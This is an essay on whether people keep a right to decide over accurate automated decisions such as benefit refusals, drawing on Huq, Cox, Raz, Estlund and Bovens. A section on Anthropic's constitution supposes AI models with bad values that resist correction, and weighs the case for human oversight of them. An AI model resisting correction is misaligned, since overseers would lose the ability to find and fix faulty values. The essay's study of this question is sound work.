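# Why people may keep authority and responsibility over automated decisions that are accurate

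## What it means to keep a person in charge of a correct decision

Governments and companies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a welfare benefit, a loan, bail or a place in a hospital programme. Lawmakers often require that a person take part in these decisions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report more than forty government policies with such a requirement in the United States. The usual justification is that machines make mistakes and a person can catch them. That justification weakens as the machines improve, and it doesn't apply to decisions the machine gets right. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have therefore asked whether there is any reason to keep a person involved when the machine is accurate.

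Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year. Its officials get 90% of them right, which leaves 1,000 errors. An automated system gets 98% right, which leaves 200, so the office adopts it. The system refuses a claim from a woman whose income is slightly above the legal limit. The refusal is correct, because her file records her income accurately and the system applied the limit set by law. A careful official would also have refused her.

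If the claimant wanted only what the law gives her, she has no reason to object to the result. She might still object that nobody at the office decided her claim, or that a software firm she has never heard of now has a say in her life. People who think the office owes her the best available decision, whoever or whatever makes it, will reply that she is merely unhappy with a correct refusal. Whether they are right depends partly on what "correct" covers and on what it means to be in charge.

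### What "98% right" can mean

A prediction is accurate when it matches what later happens, as when a system forecasts that a claimant will find work within six months and she does. A decision can also match a rule, as when a benefits office pays everyone the law entitles to benefits and no one else. A decision is right all things considered only if the rule is also good and suits the person concerned.

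Software can apply its rule perfectly and still reach a wrong decision. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided carer. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. The entry was literally true, but software relying on it could misjudge how much care the person needed.

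Predictions have the same weakness. A healthcare system chose patients for a programme of extra care using an algorithm that forecast each patient's costs. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because they had cost less to treat than other patients who were equally sick. A more accurate forecast of costs would not have fixed this. Barocas and colleagues raise the possibility that the healthcare system may really have wanted to save money, in which case the fault lay in that goal, which the forecast served well.

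For systems that learn to copy officials' past decisions, "right" means only that the machine agrees with the officials. The invented office cannot be using that measure, because a system marked against the officials' answers could never beat them. Its 98% must mean that decisions match the rule on the true facts. This doesn't show whether the income limit itself is fair, but suppose that it is, to make the problem as hard as possible. The claimant then has no grounds to criticise the outcome, so any complaint must be about something else.

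Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, similarly assumes an AI that executes any task flawlessly once people have set the goals and constraints. Yao then points out that "an accurate map does not choose the destination". One example is a system that classifies benefit claims correctly while the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. The assumption is useful because it sets errors aside, but it cannot prove that a machine lacks authority over goals, since Yao stipulates that people set them.

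The office's record measures accuracy on average, which is the share of outputs that meet the standard over many cases. It does not establish correctness in the case, which is whether a particular output meets the standard. Nor does it give the probability that a refusal is wrong. Suppose a system that is 98% accurate decides 10,000 claims, refusing 2,000 and making 200 errors. One refusal in ten is wrong if all the errors are wrongful refusals, but none is wrong if they are all wrongful awards.

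Barocas and colleagues illustrate the gap with a car insurer that charges more for bright red sports cars, based on sound statistics, and so overcharges a highly skilled driver who owns one. They note that the problem is not unique to machines, since human officials also generalise from past cases. The problem gives the benefits office a reason to let every refused claimant appeal, including those whose appeals will fail, because nobody there knows which 200 decisions are wrong until someone checks. That reason still depends on the existence of errors, so it would weaken if there were fewer of them.

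### Power over the claimant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments give others a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give others a reason to act. A doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical authority. The system is plausibly one too, because, given its record, its output gives officials and the claimant a reason to believe that she does not qualify.

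A refusal closes the woman's file and may require her to repay an advance, so it does more than tell her she is over the limit. Practical authority is the standing to make decisions that bind others. Most theorists hold that a directive from a proper authority binds because of its source, whatever its content. A stranger who worked out that the woman was over the limit could tell her so, but would have no standing to refuse her.

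Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of holding power to make decisions about others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat it as a relation between those who decide and the people the decisions are about, called decision subjects. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they ask who exercises power, how, and for what ends. On their account, accuracy concerns how power is exercised and legitimacy concerns who exercises it, so neither establishes the other. Someone with an excellent record as an investor might manage a reckless friend's money far better than the friend does, but would still have no right to take over the account. This example does not settle the question, because other philosophers tie the right to rule much more closely to good results.

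Before the change, an official refused claimants under powers that the law gave to the office. Now the firm that built the system may have decided how to average irregular earnings, which is a policy choice. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that automation brings in outside experts who have never gone through whatever process justified the original institution's power. But they see no need for a new justification where an institution already holds a power legitimately and automation changes neither the power nor who holds it. The claimant cannot tell which of these situations she is in from the fact that her refusal was correct.

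Legitimacy is also distinct from justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a disagreement about how the two are related. Philip Pettit holds that a state can be just without being legitimate if it imposes a just social order in an inappropriate way. John Rawls thought that just political institutions are always legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust. Even on Rawls's view, one correct refusal would not be enough to make the office's power over her legitimate, because his view concerns whole institutions.

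Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide. If every claimant trusts an office's automated system, the office has perceived legitimacy, but it may still lack the right to use the system on them. Stone and Mittelstadt recall that the public regarded Volkswagen and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect such mistakes to be common with automated systems, which look objective and people stop questioning once they use them every day.

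*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes accuracy in public agencies as "necessary but insufficient" and calls for reason-giving, participation and review as well. One of its arguments is that opaque procedures lead to errors and loss of trust, which does not apply to a claimant who trusts the system and whose claim it judged correctly. Its other argument, drawn from administrative law, does apply to her because it requires a state that coerces people to act through reasoned and reviewable procedures.

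### Answering for the refusal

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the definition of accountability that much of the literature uses. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the actor is the benefits office, and the forum might be a court, an ombudsman or a parliament.

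Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, so a public consultation before the office bought the system would count as participation, not accountability. He also allows accountability to end in approval. If an ombudsman opened the woman's file, questioned the officials and concluded that they had done well, the officials would have been held fully to account even though no one had made an error.

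A person is answerable when others can properly ask for her reasons, whether or not she did anything wrong. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish this from blame. Someone who answers may offer a justification, which shows that the conduct was not faulty, or an excuse, which admits the fault and explains why blame would be unfair. The claimant would receive a justification that states the claimant's income, the limit and the law. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats answerability as the first step of accountability. An official at the counter can take that step even if no forum could penalise the office.

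It is less obvious who that official should be. Baum and colleagues discuss people who send AI agents to act for them, for example to handle their correspondence, and hold that these people are answerable because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. The head of the benefits office had that chance, but a caseworker who never chose the system may not have.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that society may demand an explanation even when a decision's inputs and outputs appear proper. It gives the example of company boards, which have the power and sometimes the incentive to enrich themselves at others' expense. Such a demand guards against wrongdoing hidden behind a proper appearance, so there is much less reason for it once everyone accepts that the decision really is correct.

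The remaining terms describe a person's place in the process. Final say is the power to confirm, change or reject an output before it takes effect. A human in the loop takes part in each decision before it takes effect, but may have much less power than that. Crootof and colleagues define the term loosely, as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", because regulators tend to think of it that way, though they warn that this definition misleads. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) narrow the definition by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the refusal letter cannot go out until an official signs it, the official is in the loop, however routine the signature. If the letter goes out on Friday unless an official stops it, they call the official's position "on the loop".

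Either official could have the final say over the woman's claim. But a person can be a gate without having the final say. A clerk who types in her income is a gate, because no decision can be made without the figures, but the clerk can't reject anything.

In practice, offices blur these roles. An entry in a public algorithm register describes caseworkers who use Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits claims, as humans in the loop who have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel compelled to accept an output that looks neutral. This warning comes from an analysis of possible hazards, which did not measure how often this happens.

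Some reasons for having the person there do not depend on mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list correcting errors among the roles of a human in the loop, but the claimant was correctly refused, so there is no error to correct. They also list justifying the decision to her and respecting her dignity, and both may still call for a person even though the refusal was correct.

### Who answers for errors, and who may decide

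Accountability for errors and authority to decide are separate questions, and an office can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the director lets the software firm decide claims but has no legal power to do so. The firm keeps complete records, and an ombudsman traces all 200 errors. The firm explains each one, pays compensation and repairs the fault. Accountability for errors is then complete, but nobody entitled to give the firm power over claimants has done so. This is as true for the woman who was correctly refused as it is for the 200 people whose claims were decided wrongly.

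In the reverse case, a parliament authorises the office to use the system after an open debate, and claimants vote and campaign like everyone else. But the law creates no complaints body and the office keeps no logs, so when errors occur, nobody has to explain them or face consequences. The office can give a good reason why it may decide, but it cannot say who answers for its errors. Some people will object that power without accountability is never fully legitimate, which may well be true. Accountability would then be one of several conditions of legitimacy, and the example of the software firm would still show that meeting it is not sufficient.

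An early and often repeated statement of the worry is about who answers for the result. A page said to come from an internal IBM training course in 1979 reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that "a computer must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image of the page to a social media post of February 2017. The person who posted it later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist searched for the presentation but did not find it. The date therefore rests on that person's word, although IBM's website now attributes the line to a 1979 training manual. Bonderud (2025) uses the line there, in *AI decision-making*, to ask who is responsible if an AI makes a poor choice.

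The "therefore" in the IBM text needs a further premise, that whatever makes a decision must also answer for it. An office could deny this and have its director answer for everything the system does. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues that people can monitor and correct computers far more easily than employees, and that social punishment is only a means to a goal. This is a strong reply if the goal is fewer errors, but it doesn't give the claimant anyone to question in Bovens's sense, which she could want even after a correct refusal. She might also complain that nobody was entitled to give the director or the machine this power over her. Neither the IBM text nor Masley's reply addresses that complaint, which could hold even if the director answers for every output and engineers can correct the machine overnight.

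Different kinds of evidence bear on these complaints. Philosophical argument can help establish whether a correctly refused claimant has a complaint worth taking seriously, while law determines which complaints a court or regulator will hear. Surveys measure perceived legitimacy. Experiments can show whether giving a person the final say improves or worsens an accurate system's results, and field studies can show whether officials use that power in practice.

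## The argument that people are owed the better decision, whoever makes it

The legal scholar Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) is the fullest defence of the view that the benefits office owes its claimants the best available decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Huq examined four possible grounds for a legal right to have a person decide: accuracy across the population, the interests of the person concerned, the quality of the decision procedure, and the effects on everyone else. He concluded that none of them supports such a right in general.

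Huq first interprets the right as a right to human judgment after a machine-learning system has classified someone. For the claimant, that means an official who reviews her case once the system has refused it, or who decides it instead of the system. A right to just some human involvement would change nothing, because people already choose each system's structure, its training data and what it predicts.

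### Accuracy and the wish to be heard

American courts treat due process as a limit on how often a procedure goes wrong. They do not promise every person a correct result, and they accept that criminal trials will send some innocent people to prison. On that understanding, the procedure that makes fewer errors is better on accuracy, and Huq thinks this will often be the machine in tasks that a person or a machine could do. He cites Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes, who estimated that forecasts could cut the rate of repeat offending among people released after domestic violence charges from 20% to 10%. He also mentions Flint, Michigan, which, under pressure from residents, gave up an effective tool for locating defective water pipes. Huq takes seriously that errors may fall more heavily on one racial group than another, but he treats this as a problem of equality that switching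 to officials who make more errors would not solve.

The claimant may want to take part for its own sake, but Huq is unpersuaded. He doubts that a hurried official shows people more respect than a machine does, and he notes that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. The remaining claim may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how to deal with the state.

The wish to give reasons is harder to dismiss, because giving them can change the result. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check mistakenly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when one person took the trouble to look. It seems obvious that Taylor should have had a right to that person's attention.

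Huq answers by asking what would happen if everyone had the right. Reviewers correct some errors and introduce others. He cites studies in which probation officers overrode risk scores and made the predictions less accurate. He also notes that federal judges' sentences differed more from one another after 2005, when the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. The sentencing evidence is weaker because it measures how much judges differ, and there is no agreed correct sentence to compare theirs with.

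Review can fail to reduce errors. Suppose the benefits system refuses 2,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. Everyone refused appeals, and the officials who hear the appeals decide 90% of them correctly, whether or not the system did. They reverse 180 of the 200 wrong refusals, but they also award benefits to 180 of the 1,800 people rightly refused. With the 20 wrong refusals they miss, that makes 200 errors, as many as before the appeals. If only 100 of the refusals had been wrong, review would have doubled the errors from 100 to 200.

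However, the totals don't show that review changed who bears the errors. In the first case, the office had wrongly refused 200 people before review, and afterwards it had wrongly refused 20 and wrongly paid 180. Anyone who thinks it is worse to leave an eligible person without money than to pay an ineligible one will call that an improvement. Huq objects that wrong payments have victims too, because the money could have gone to someone in need. That is a fair point, but the office would still have to decide how many wrong payments are as bad as one wrong refusal.

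The office could hear appeals only from people whom the system narrowly refused, but Huq thinks the wrong people would often appeal. In *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay in Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents challenging low exam grades that their children deserved and persuading fallible reviewers to raise them. He adds that where the law fixes which facts count, an appellant may have nothing relevant to say. If a system ignores a fact that matters, he thinks its designers should add it for everybody, which would help more people than a series of successful appeals.

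The point about fixed rules counts against the claimant, whose file was accurate, but not against Taylor. Her problem was a false record, and she was well placed to know it was false.

Human review does not always make decisions worse. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of the labels were false. When officials worked with the system, the false share was about 44%. Huq gives both figures in the Psyche essay and says the officials did little better than a coin flip. But they still cut the false share roughly in half, so his argument against individual review depends on the system already being good.

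### The procedure, and everyone else

A government can wrong someone by the way it reaches a decision, even if it could have reached the same decision properly. If it refuses a permit because of the applicant's religion, it wrongs the applicant even if there were other grounds for refusing. A claimant who was correctly refused could make this kind of complaint, and Huq considers two versions of it.

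One argument is that the state must act on reasons. Huq replies that the state often gives none, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a system's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. The other argument is that the state must treat people as individuals. Huq replies that officials generalise too, and that a system can take in facts about the particular person.

Huq does find one real difference, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room who knows this has good grounds to bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen red if the screen had been red. Punishment deters only if it rests on evidence like the friend's. Someone penalized because of statistics about people like him would be penalized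 whatever he did, so he has no reason to behave. Huq accepts this as an objection to using purely statistical evidence to establish what someone did. But he says that governments mostly use machine learning to predict, and that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's.

The remaining ground Huq considers is the effect of automation on people outside the case. Automation makes power easier to use, so governments may use more of it, and Huq allows that this could be a reason to keep people in control of armed drones. Staff may trust a system too readily. Organisations with large stores of data may gain power over everyone else. Officials who keep deciding cases may keep the law open to revision. Huq sympathises with several of these worries, but he doubts that scattered individuals could remedy them by each insisting on a human decision. He prefers audits or direct limits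 on concentrated power.

Under Huq's argument, a legislature could still keep officials because they slow the state down or help the law develop. He denies only that these benefits give each claimant a personal right to have an official decide their case.

### From a human decision to a better one

In place of that right, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". A well-calibrated system, in his sense, does not rely on flawed data, meets its industry's performance standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense, in which a forecast is calibrated if, for example, the events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He would have auditors or an ombudsman enforce the right by examining the system as a whole. On this view, someone in Taylor's position should ask whether the system that classified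 her was flawed, because an error in her case does not by itself show that she was wronged.

Huq limits the proposal to tasks that suit machines. It excludes decisions where there is too little data or nothing well defined to predict, and decisions with an ethical component.

Cary Coglianese, who directs a programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the idea further in *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay for The Regulatory Review. He argues that if machines do better on the measures that matter, there is at least a presumption against any right to an inferior human decision. He expects that calls for human decisions may one day give way to calls for a right to machine ones. He notes that some people already wait years for an official to decide their case, and he cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, which apparently works so well that people who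 use it are more likely to use eBay again than people who never had a dispute.

Coglianese forecasts what people will demand, and the eBay example is limited evidence for that because eBay buyers, unlike benefits claimants, can go elsewhere. The moral claim behind the forecast is that people have a right to the better decision. If that is true, an office that kept its old officials, with their 1,000 errors a year, would already be wronging its claimants by refusing to automate.

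Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. What people can demand of an official decision is that it serve certain values, such as accuracy, equality, privacy and a chance to correct the facts.
2. Designers and officials can specify and measure these values well enough to tell which of two procedures is better.
3. For some kinds of decision, a machine serves these values better than a person does.
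4. So for those kinds of decision, people have no right to a human decision, and they may have a right to the machine's.

Experiments can test whether a machine does better at a given task, but the argument's opening premise is a moral claim, and it does not address who is entitled to decide. Huq partly acknowledges this gap in a footnote about theorists who hold that the state has moral authority over people only if it involves them personally in its legal processes. He does not find their view compelling, but he says he cannot completely answer it because he has no full theory of the state's legitimacy.

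Even someone who thinks that good decisions are all people can demand still needs the premise that "better" can be specified and measured.

### When designers are unsure what "better" means

Cox (2026) disputes that premise in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, whose title refers to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imagined ideal judge. She argues that a right to a better decision is of little use when the people building the machine are unsure what a better decision would be. She doesn't claim that human judges are better in every respect, and she rejects the common argument that they explain their decisions better.

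She calls this condition normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain after every fact is known. It differs from disagreement, because a designer working alone can have it. It also differs from the technical problem of getting a machine to do what its designer wants, because an uncertain designer doesn't know what to want. Cox illustrates the technical problem with a children's television programme in which children tell a robot to make sure that they never have to clean their playroom again, and the robot puts them in the bin. The children knew what they wanted, but their instruction didn't express it.

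Cox writes about judges and theories of judging, but her reasoning also applies to the benefits office. Suppose the law sets an income limit but does not specify how to treat people whose earnings vary. The designers consider an annual standard, which averages earnings over the year, and a monthly standard, which counts only the current month. They are 90% confident that the office should use the annual standard and 10% confident that it should use the monthly one.

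A fruit picker applies in winter. Her average income is slightly above the limit, but she has earned nothing this month. Paying her would be a mistake that costs the office a modest sum if the annual standard is right, while refusing her would be a mistake that leaves her without money for food if the monthly standard is right. We can weight the first mistake at 1 and the second at 50.

| | Cost if the annual standard is right (90%) | Cost if the monthly standard is right (10%) | Expected cost |
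|---|---|---|---|
| Pay her | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Refuse her | 0 | 50 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |

The office should pay her, even though it is 90% confident in a standard under which she does not qualify. Refusing would make sense only if the grave mistake were less than nine times as bad as the small one. Designers who choose the more likely standard will build a system that refuses her. If auditors also apply the annual standard, they will count the refusal as correct, and the office's 98% figure will not reflect the problem.

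Choosing one standard can be a mistake even when nobody compares the stakes. Suppose the designers are 51% confident in the annual standard and 49% confident in the monthly one. In the fruit picker's borderline case, the annual standard allows the office either to pay or to refuse, while the monthly standard requires it to pay. Decision theorists say that paying dominates refusing, because paying is acceptable under both standards and refusing is acceptable under only one. A system that follows only the annual standard might still refuse her, which has a 49% risk of being a mistake and no benefit under the annual standard.

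The table assumes that the two mistakes can be measured on one scale. Cox admits that rival theories may not share a scale, that some may not have one, and that nobody has solved this problem. An official handling the fruit picker's claim would face the same difficulty, and might well pick a favourite standard and stop thinking about it. So Cox has a strong case against fixing one objective in advance, but she has not shown that officials handle the uncertainty well.

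Officials can, however, settle fewer claims at a time. Cox calls this the scope of choice. Designers settle thousands of claims at once when they fix a system's objective, whereas an official can decide the fruit picker's claim and leave the next one open. Her claim may also be the one that makes somebody notice the problem with averaging. This weakens Huq's point about fixed rules, because a claimant who has no fact that matters under the designers' reading of the rule may still have one that casts doubt on that reading.

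Settling many cases at once is sometimes the right choice. Cox's example is a driver's rule never to swerve for squirrels. The rule works badly when a kangaroo appears, but kangaroos may be so rare that the rule is still worth having. A benefits office that mostly sees people on steady wages may reasonably take the same view, as long as it has some way of handling people with irregular wages, such as fruit pickers.

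Huq had already made an exception for ethical decisions, but it would be hard to apply to the fruit picker's case. Hers is a routine benefits claim, the sort of work he thought suitable for machines, and the ethical question was hidden in how to add up her earnings. Cox also doubts that the exception will last, because it rested partly on what machines could not do in 2020, and language models now write plausible legal opinions and moral arguments.

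Her objection, as she says, applies mainly to machines with a single fixed objective. Some researchers build systems that treat the objective as unknown, act cautiously and ask people when unsure. A benefits system of that type could consider both standards and send the fruit picker's claim to an official. Cox thinks such machines might suit even courts. People would keep a role as long as their answers were useful, which is a weaker guarantee than a right to a human decision.

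### Bad officials do not make good machines

The faults of human decision-makers do not show that a machine would decide better. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the reasoning that machines would do better because people decide badly. Even if officials are biased, tired and inconsistent, a machine may be worse, or better at one part of the job and worse at another.

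Solove and Matsumi also question whether there is always a correct answer against which to compare the two. There is one for whether a defendant committed a crime, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for, and even a perfect forecast of reoffending would not settle how much weight a judge should give it. Forecasts are also hard to check, because the sentence affects what happens next. If a court imprisons a man because a tool rates him as dangerous, nobody finds out what he would have done if free, and prison may change how he behaves afterwards.

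This is a good objection to anyone who argues from human failings alone. It has less force against Huq, who asks for a comparison, or against the benefits office, which judged the officials and the system by the same rule on the same facts. Solove and Matsumi's worry that machines favour whatever fits into numbers is also dated, since language models can now read a claimant's letter or a caseworker's notes. Their warning about consistency has held up better. A prejudiced official harms the people whose cases that official decides, but a prejudiced system applies the same prejudice to every claimant in the country.

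### Keeping control until someone has checked

To get the office's figure of 98%, somebody must also have taken a sample of decisions, found out what the claimants really earned and counted the mistakes. Before that, the office had only the firm's word, and the firm could have been honestly wrong about its own product. This gives people a provisional reason to keep authority over a machine that may be excellent, because they do not yet know that it is.

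The AI company Anthropic relies on this reason in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have and is used in training them. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote most of the document, ask Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other values, including its broader ethical ones. They ask this because training is "still far from perfect". A model could end up with mistaken beliefs or bad values without anyone knowing, perhaps including the model itself, so people need to be able to find and correct such faults. They deny that being open to correction matters more than being good.

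Askell and Carlsmith support this by comparing the possible outcomes. If a model has good values, accepting correction should lose very little, because its overseers will rarely stop it from doing something very important. Accepting correction also lets them avert a disaster if the model's values are bad. A model with good values that resists correction may do no harm either, but only because its developers were lucky enough to give it good values.

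A little algebra shows what the comparison depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the model has bad values, *D* the damage that oversight would then prevent, and *c* the cost of holding back a good model. Oversight is worth having when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

With invented figures of 5% for *p*, 1,000 for *D* and 10 for *c*, the expected benefit is 50 and the expected cost is 9.5. If better testing brings *p* down to 0.1%, the benefit falls to 1 and the cost rises to almost 10, so oversight does more harm than good. Oversight would also be worth less if the overseers were bad at spotting trouble, since *D* counts only the damage they would prevent.

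Askell and Carlsmith accept that the case will weaken. They expect the restrictions to loosen as researchers get better at aligning models and understanding how they work, and they want to give models more autonomy as trust grows. They admit that Anthropic may be controlling a trustworthy model in ways the company would regret if it could verify that the model was trustworthy.

The oversight they mean is the power to stop, correct or retrain a model, and when Anthropic, its business customers and users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes decide. This view does not require an official to sign each refusal letter. Applied to the benefits office, it would support regular checks on samples of decisions and the power to switch the system off, which is close to what Huq wants from auditors. He opposes a right to review in every case but does not object to people inspecting the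 whole system.

Testing will not remove every doubt of this kind. Even if auditors proved that the system always applies the annual standard correctly, the fruit picker could still be right that the office should have used the monthly one. That doubt shrinks only as people become surer of what the office ought to do. But it is still a doubt about whether the decisions are good, so if people resolved it, the provisional case would no longer hold.

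An objection based on legitimacy would still hold if a software firm were proved never to make a mistake, because accuracy would not entitle the firm to decide claims. Askell and Carlsmith cite both uncertainty and legitimacy to explain why they would rather enter an age of advanced AI with power spread roughly as it is today than under more centralised control, even control guided by appealing values. They are uncertain about what is beneficial in the long run, and further knowledge could reduce that uncertainty. They also care whether the process is fair, inclusive and legitimate, and knowing more about the outcome would not make an unfair process fair.

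## Why being right may not give the right to decide

Anyone who says that a software firm would have no right to decide benefit claims, even if its decisions were accurate, needs to explain what does give somebody that right. The most influential modern account, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, ties the right closely to good decisions. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, roughly, is that obeying can be justified when it helps people do what they already had reason to do.

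### Authority as a service

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority is normally legitimate if people are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, illustrate this with a speed limit. A driver already has reasons not to endanger people. Over the years she will act on them better by keeping to the posted limit than by judging a safe speed at every bend, so the limit has authority over her.

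The benefits system passes this test most easily as an authority over the caseworkers. They already have reason to pay people who are legally entitled to benefits and to refuse the rest. They get 90% of claims right on their own and would get 98% right by following the system. The claimant has fewer relevant reasons, but she may, for example, have reason to repay an advance that she was never entitled to. If the system is more accurate than she is about whether she has such reasons, it passes the test for her too.

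A single correct answer would not be enough to give the system legitimate authority. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, imagines a flight attendant who panics in an emergency and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone off the plane. She thinks the attendant has no legitimate authority, because he doesn't know what he is doing. On her reading of Raz, an authority must have expertise or be willing to defer to it. The argument for the system's authority therefore rests on its record over many cases, and its correct answer about this woman adds little.

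Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects. A system that checks the claimant's income against the limit does this. A system that guessed her income from her postcode and surname might also be 98% accurate, but neither is a reason to refuse her.

According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the subject's own reasons on the matter, so she should not weigh it alongside them. The office's numbers show why this makes sense, even though it sounds servile. Suppose a caseworker and the system both decide the same 10,000 claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 1,160 claims, of which the system will be right about 980 and the caseworker about 180. If she follows her own view whenever they disagree, she will get 90% of all the claims right, the same as without the system. Overriding the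 system gives better results than always following it only if more than half of her overrides are among the 180 claims she is right about.

Raz adds an independence condition, because in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A system that could predict happy marriages with 98% accuracy would have no authority over whom the claimant marries. Her eligibility for public money is different, since hardly anyone thinks she should decide her own claim. The condition would apply if the office paid only those who took up the career the software chose for them.

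An accurate machine also has to be one that people can tell deserves to be followed. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on AI far more capable than the people it governs, notes that Raz asks subjects only to assess an authority's record, not to understand its reasoning. It adds that a very large gap in ability could make even that assessment impossible. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, similarly criticises Raz's theory for requiring that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. *Authority and Expertise* proposes a related limit. If an expert's authority exists to make up for people's unreliability, it is justified only when obeying the expert does not expose them to much the same problem. A claimant who misjudges her own eligibility may be just as bad at telling a system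 that is 98% accurate from one that is 60% accurate.

Independent audits would largely deal with this for an ordinary benefits system, but not for the software firm that the director let decide claims without any legal power to do so. The firm's decisions are as accurate as the office's would be, so the firm satisfies the normal justification thesis. Raz also holds that a political authority normally needs real power over its subjects, because much of its value lies in coordinating what they do. That rules out a charity that runs a copy of the software and posts its own refusals, which everyone would ignore, but the firm already has that power. A defender of Raz could say that people have reasons to support lawful institutions and that obeying the firm would undermine those institutions. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on lawfulness to rule out the firm, because accuracy alone does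 not.

### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) denies that knowing best confers a right to rule. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But he asks anyone who infers authority from this expertise, "what makes you boss?", and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy.

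Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one religion is true, including everything it implies about politics. If knowledge gave people the right to rule, its followers could rule over everyone else, including people who doubted it in good faith. Estlund thinks this is plainly wrong. He argues that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable from every qualified point of view. Racist or vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken views do. So even real expertise doesn't justify rule by experts if reasonable people can doubt that expertise.

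He argued this further in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving more political weight to people who understand economics. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he allowed that researchers could check whether the educated are skewed by race, class, gender or religion, but argued that citizens could still reasonably suspect a bias nobody had thought to look for. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that the appeal to what is generally acceptable came close to a circular defence of democracy.

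Caplan's comparison works against anyone who defends majority rule by numbers alone, but Estlund does not defend it that way. He points out that a coin toss would also treat citizens equally, since none of them would have any chance of changing the outcome, and that nobody would accept government by coin toss. He compares democracy to a jury. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, and the verdict binds him partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. In Estlund's view, democratic laws bind in the same way, because the procedure does better than chance and better than any other generally acceptable procedure. Accuracy therefore matters to him, but a more accurate procedure, if one exists, does not automatically displace a less accurate one.

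His reasons for doubting experts apply to some decisions in the benefits system more than others. An auditor of any political persuasion can check whether software applied a fixed income limit correctly, and it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably object to the result. But no audit could show that the software chose well between the annual and monthly standards for the fruit picker, and people might suspect a hidden bias. Even for the income limit, a record that no one disputes only removes an objection to the software, and someone must still have the right to use it.

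### Advice, demands and where expertise runs out

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, similarly complains that being cleverer than other people does not entitle anyone to give them orders. He rejects the normal justification thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept someone's authority and as a test of whether a state is morally legitimate. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* also concludes that the thesis does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate.

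The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall describes a case in which the thesis seems to give the wrong answer. A financial expert tells a man how to save for retirement, and he would do best by treating everything she says as an order. If he spends the money on a boat instead, he is foolish, but he has not disobeyed anyone. Darwall argues that authority includes the standing to make demands and to hold people to account for ignoring them. A woman whose foot is being stepped on has that standing, and so do bystanders, as members of the moral community, even if they know no more than the man stepping on her foot. In Darwall's view, expertise alone cannot give someone this standing, though a democratic election can.

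Peter reports that Raz accepted part of this, agreeing that an expert's view about what is good to do is not an authoritative instruction. Expertise counts when it comes with something else, such as a need to coordinate people or to draw a definite line where the boundary is vague. An income limit is such a line. Research alone can't establish the correct figure, but the office can't pay anyone until somebody sets one.

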